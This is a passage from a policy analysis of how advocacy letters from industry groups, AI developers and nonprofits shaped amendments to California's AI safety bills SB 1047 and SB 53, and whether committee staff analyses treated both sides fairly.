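The coalition described the bill as imposing a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error. That figure is the maximum, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. The coalition also wanted more flexibility than the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, because a developer may not know all the facts by then. The bill partly addresses this by allowing amended reports. The coalition's last request was for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, which the bill does not provide. A correction period would make sense for a missing document,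 but less sense for a concealed serious incident.

### Should smaller developers be exempt?

The coalition mainly argued that SB 53 should regulate models according to their risk, whatever the size of the developer. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. The working group had used the same example and cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics. Anthropic and the coalition both claimed the working group's support, but on this point the coalition had the stronger case.

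But the coalition overstated the bill's exemption. It wrote that SB 53 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations only if their developers had at least $500 million in annual revenue. The bill also covers smaller developers of such models, with lighter duties. They do not have to publish a full safety framework, but they must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules.

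SB 53 does not apply at all to models trained with less than 10^26 operations, whoever makes them and even if they turn out to be dangerous. The coalition had also made this point in July, calling computing power a flawed proxy for risk that could soon be out of date.

Its own alternative, a rule based on capabilities, would require someone to test a model before anyone knew whether the rule applied, and the September letter does not propose a way to do this. Computing power and revenue are crude measures, but a company can check both in advance.

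The opponents also disagreed about small companies. The Chamber of Progress said the safety protocols would burden startups, while CalChamber's coalition complained that the bill left out small developers. In July the coalition had itself warned against stifling innovation by developers with fewer resources. A capability-based rule could in principle satisfy both concerns by covering small developers only if their models are dangerous.

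### OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz

None of these five companies is on any of the seven lists, though Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had been on the July 2024 list for SB 1047.

OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked the state to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The AI news site Transformer reported this in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Like Anthropic's 2024 letter, OpenAI's went to the governor, not to a committee.

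The proposal would have weakened SB 53 considerably, because developers that had signed the European code could have met California's requirements without the public disclosure central to the bill. According to Transformer, most frontier developers except Meta had already signed the code, which requires safety frameworks and model reports but does not require companies to publish them in full. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted fewer bills. Lehane's letter is compatible with that, but also with a sincere wish to avoid overlapping rules.

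In August, Meta launched a political action committee in California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another committee, Leading the Future. Transformer described both as efforts to discourage AI regulation. This makes it plausible that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 53, but it isn't a stated position on the bill.

There is even less evidence of Google's and Microsoft's positions. Anthropic named both as companies with safety practices like its own, but that is not evidence that they wanted those practices to become law.

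The companies' absence from the lists does not mean they were neutral. Transformer reported that the industry was making its case mostly in Wiener's office, complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. CalChamber was speaking for at least some AI developers. Its representative, Ronak Daylami, told the July hearing that nobody understood the technology better than "our own developers", and that CalChamber was still discussing the bill with its members. She did not name them. The coalition's July letter referred to "competing viewpoints in industry", so its members did not all agree, and its objections can't be attributed to any one of these companies.

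## How did committee staff use the letters, and did the letters change the bills?

The letters probably changed both bills, but one successful objection increased AI developers' duties. Staff could list a letter's sender, quote its argument, or cite the argument as a reason for an amendment. Listing a sender is not evidence that the letter had influence, and staff sometimes quoted arguments only to reject them.

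The clearest evidence that a letter changed a bill is an analysis in which committee staff quote the letter and then describe an amendment that addresses it. Staff did this twice in June 2024, both times with objections from CalChamber. Other amendments resembled what an organization had requested, but staff did not name the organization, so its letter may have had little influence on the change.

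### The exemption CalChamber called a catch-22

Early versions of SB 1047 required developers to decide, before training a covered model, whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone create a biological weapon. Developers who could rule it out certified this to the state and were exempt from most of the bill's safety duties. The others had to put safeguards in place before training, including cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. They could then train the model, unless an unreasonable risk remained, and test it again afterwards. In April the bill called a finding that ruled out hazardous capabilities a "positive safety determination", and by June it gave developers who could make that finding a "limited duty exemption".

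CalChamber's coalition argued that SB 1047 put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model to test it, but could not train it before making the bill's safety finding. In April, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted the argument and rejected it. They wrote that the bill only required developers to determine *whether* they could make the finding, and that most would probably be unable to. Those developers could still go ahead with safeguards.

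CalChamber repeated the argument almost word for word in June, and this time staff accepted it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted CalChamber to explain why the exemption put developers in "an impossible position". The committee's amendments then removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to set up a governance program and assess the model's risks.

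CalChamber probably did not want the exemption abolished. In the passage staff quoted, it objected to the timing of the determination, not to exempting safe models. Staff also had their own reason for abolishing the exemption, which would have been enough without CalChamber's letter. The bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them.

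The Senate staff read the bill more accurately, since a developer that couldn't rule out danger in advance was still allowed to train. But CalChamber had a point too, because an exemption that almost nobody could claim before training was of little use at that stage.

### The shutdown rule

CalChamber had more success with its objection to the "full shutdown" rule. Before the June amendments, a full shutdown meant stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer controlled by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. The bill excluded some copies obtained under a licence. CalChamber found this exclusion hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient", and warned that developers would hesitate to release open models if they might be liable for uses they couldn't control.

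Staff quoted the objection and described the amendment that addressed it. The new definition covered the training of a model, the model itself, and only those derivatives the developer controlled. Staff added that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model.

CalChamber's opposition can't fully explain the change to the rule, because staff also wrote that the rule had caused "constant consternation for the open-source community". CalChamber acknowledged that earlier amendments had begun to address that community's concerns.

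It also got only part of what it wanted. In the same passage, CalChamber had argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. The June amendments made the bill stricter for developers in two related ways:

- Under the old text, a developer could copy its own model onto other hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative. The amendments closed this loophole.
- The old text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which staff thought might only require them to try. The amendments turned this into a clear prohibition.

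### Independent audits

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023, supported SB 1047 but wanted more oversight. The spring version of the bill only recommended that developers conduct audits, using third parties "as appropriate". In its letter, the institute objected that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It proposed that the Frontier Model Division, the state office the bill would have created, either audit developers itself or certify independent auditors whom developers would have to use.

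The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the proposal with approval in April and wrote that relying on independent audits "may be critical". In June, the Assembly privacy committee amended the bill to make audits mandatory. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a covered model.

This closely matches the institute's second option, but staff did not credit any letter for it in June, when the institute was not on the list of supporters. The bill already required the Division to set up an optional accreditation process for auditors, so making it compulsory was a fairly obvious step. The letter may well have contributed through the Senate analysis, which the Assembly staff had read and quoted on other points.

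The institute also wanted to remove the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes by AI models, and to limit private donors' influence on CalCompute. After the June amendments, the threshold remained, although mass casualties now also counted, and the state could still accept private donations for CalCompute.

### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic is not on the last committee list for SB 1047, dated 2 July 2024, because it sent its position letter on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if amended. Its main proposal was "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to a forum comment titled *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*. Under this proposal, companies would decide for themselves how to prevent catastrophes, and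 the state would hold them responsible if one happened. The commenter wasn't sure that the letter was genuine, but Anthropic later confirmed that it had sent a "support if amended" letter.

The committee approved an amended bill in mid-August. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It compared the new text with five of its complaints:

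- Anthropic had objected to prescriptive guidance from the Frontier Model Division. The amendments eliminated the Division, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers. The agency's guidance on safety plans would not bind developers, but its requirements for auditors would be binding.
- It had objected to enforcement before any harm occurred. The amendments narrowed this substantially, but the attorney general could still seek a court order against a developer in advance of harm.
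- It had objected to the rule that cloud providers must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. The amendments did not address this.
- It considered the deadline for reporting safety incidents too short, which was 72 hours in the June version. The amendments did not address this either.
- It thought that the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse. They remained a concern for Anthropic in August.

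Anthropic got much of what it wanted on its central concern and nothing on the three smaller ones. It probably had other requests, since it introduced those three as examples.

A later staff summary of the vetoed bill supports most of this account. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the final SB 1047 still had the customer checks, the whistleblower protections and the attorney general's power to seek court orders. But the bill also kept the Board of Frontier Models, which the June amendments had created to supervise the Division. The board would have issued safety guidance, updated the definition of a covered model and set auditing standards, so eliminating the Division was a smaller concession than it sounds.

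Senator Wiener openly credited Anthropic. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quoted him as saying that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". This is stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than the order of events alone. But the credit comes from the bill's author, not committee staff, and he included other companies. He also had a reason to emphasize compromise, with the final votes only days away. The headline *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) went further than Wiener by naming only Anthropic.

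### What opponents of SB 53 gained in September 2025

Staff linked amendments to opposition most openly in their last committee analysis of SB 53. They wrote that the bill had been narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns" and listed 13 changes. The table compares seven of these changes with the requests in the July letter from CalChamber's coalition, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

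| Subject | Before the changes | September 2025 | CalChamber coalition's July request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | None quoted |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million | Regulate by risk, not by size |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million | 60 days to correct violations |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature | Less power for the attorney general |
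| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Protect them, but don't call them employees |
| False statements about risk | Banned if materially false | Exempt if reasonable and in good faith | Ban only intentional or reckless ones |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state | Less detailed disclosure |

Some of these changes follow the letter closely. The coalition had argued that the attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide which companies the law covered, and the September bill left that decision to the Legislature. The coalition had also complained that the bill used three overlapping terms for danger. The amendments merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and excluded information already available elsewhere. The letter probably influenced these changes, although staff credited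 "opposition concerns" rather than a particular organization.

The amendments went further on contractors than the coalition had asked. The coalition had proposed a new term, "covered person", that would protect both employees and contractors without classifying contractors as employees, but the September bill protected only employees. Staff pointed out that the bill would no longer protect outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave.

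The higher revenue threshold is harder to trace to a letter. CalChamber's coalition opposed any threshold based on a developer's size, so raising the threshold moved the bill away from the coalition's position. The increase fits better with the Chamber of Progress's complaint that the bill would burden startups. The committee had added the original $100 million threshold in July to protect smaller startups, citing a transparency framework that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. Anthropic had not yet registered a position on SB 53, so its public proposal shaped the bill before its letter of support did.

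The removal of the audit requirement is the most striking reversal, because the committee had added the requirement itself. In July, less than two months before the removal, its staff wrote that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification", and that nobody would expect complete honesty from students who graded their own exams. They knew of the concern that there were too few qualified auditors, and delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the market time to grow.

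Neither of the opponents' letters quoted in July mentions audits, but both responded to the bill as it stood before the committee's amendments. Staff do not say who asked for the removal. The request may have come in an unquoted letter or in a private meeting with Wiener's office.

The opponents did not win on everything. In July the committee had agreed to a 30-day grace period for the mildest violations, but the September bill had neither the grace period nor the tiers of violations it belonged to. Another change, which staff did not include in their list of concessions, broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

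### Were the analyses even-handed?

In 2024, staff in both houses favoured the general aim of SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress had written in April that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that this claim contradicted the public statements of industry leaders and leading academics. They quoted a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. They then quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio praising the bill.

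This was a fair answer to the claim that the threats had "no basis in reality". It showed that well-informed people took the threats seriously, though it did not prove those people right.

The same staff also agreed with the opposition on several points. They agreed that the definition of a covered model lacked clarity. It included models that would perform as well on common benchmarks as a model above the computing threshold, but it was unclear which benchmarks counted. They also found the duty to follow "covered guidance", which included industry best practices, "arguably overly vague". By June the bill no longer included the benchmark test, and the committee's amendments only required developers to *consider* applicable guidance. CalChamber's coalition had criticized both provisions, but the June staff did not credit it for either change.

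The June analysis was more one-sided. Staff opened it with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees about the dangers of AI, and wrote that SB 1047 had caused much "misconception". They said its requirements "are not onerous" and were the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. They cited the high cost threshold, the narrowed shutdown rule, and the similarity of the risk assessments to what developers already claimed to do.

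Later in the same analysis, though, staff doubted that developers could meet one requirement. A developer would have remained responsible for its model after someone else fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) using less than 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model.

Staff compared this limit with what they knew about OpenAI's GPT-4. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. But OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as many. Someone else could therefore change a model considerably while its original developer remained responsible. Staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety under those conditions.

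This was close to the opponents' main complaint about liability for what others did with a model. The committee's remedy let the Frontier Model Division change the limit starting in 2027, which left the problem in place until then. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that the requirements were not onerous.

In 2025, staff gave opponents much more room than supporters. The June 2024 analysis has about half a page of arguments from each side. The July 2025 analysis has about two pages from supporters and almost seven from opponents. In September 2025, Anthropic's letter took up a little over a page and the CalChamber coalition's about two and a half. Staff added no rebuttal after the opponents' arguments, even where the coalition overstated the exemption for smaller developers and contradicted the staff's own description of the bill.

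In July 2025, committee staff printed seven pages of objections, but their analysis was not neutral. They argued strongly for audits and wrote that reactive policies "benefit no one except bad actors". Opponents may also have received more space than in 2024 for reasons that had little to do with fairness. Different staff wrote the analyses, the opponents of SB 53 wrote detailed requests for amendments, and SB 53 was a milder bill than SB 1047.

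Former senator Jerry Hill's complaint about slanted analyses best fits the June 2024 analysis, though he was speaking generally and not about the AI bills. Hill told CalMatters that publishing the letters would free legislators from relying solely on the opinions of "a couple of committee staff writers and consultants". Steve Glazer, the other former senator CalMatters interviewed, said that letters often contain useful suggestions that could help legislators find compromises. He did not accuse staff of slant.

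The 2024 staff favoured the bill, but they printed the main objections to it, acted on two of them and admitted some of the bill's weaknesses. It is harder to judge whether they chose the quotations fairly. They cut passages from several letters, marking the gaps with ellipses, and only the full letters would show whether they left out a stronger argument.
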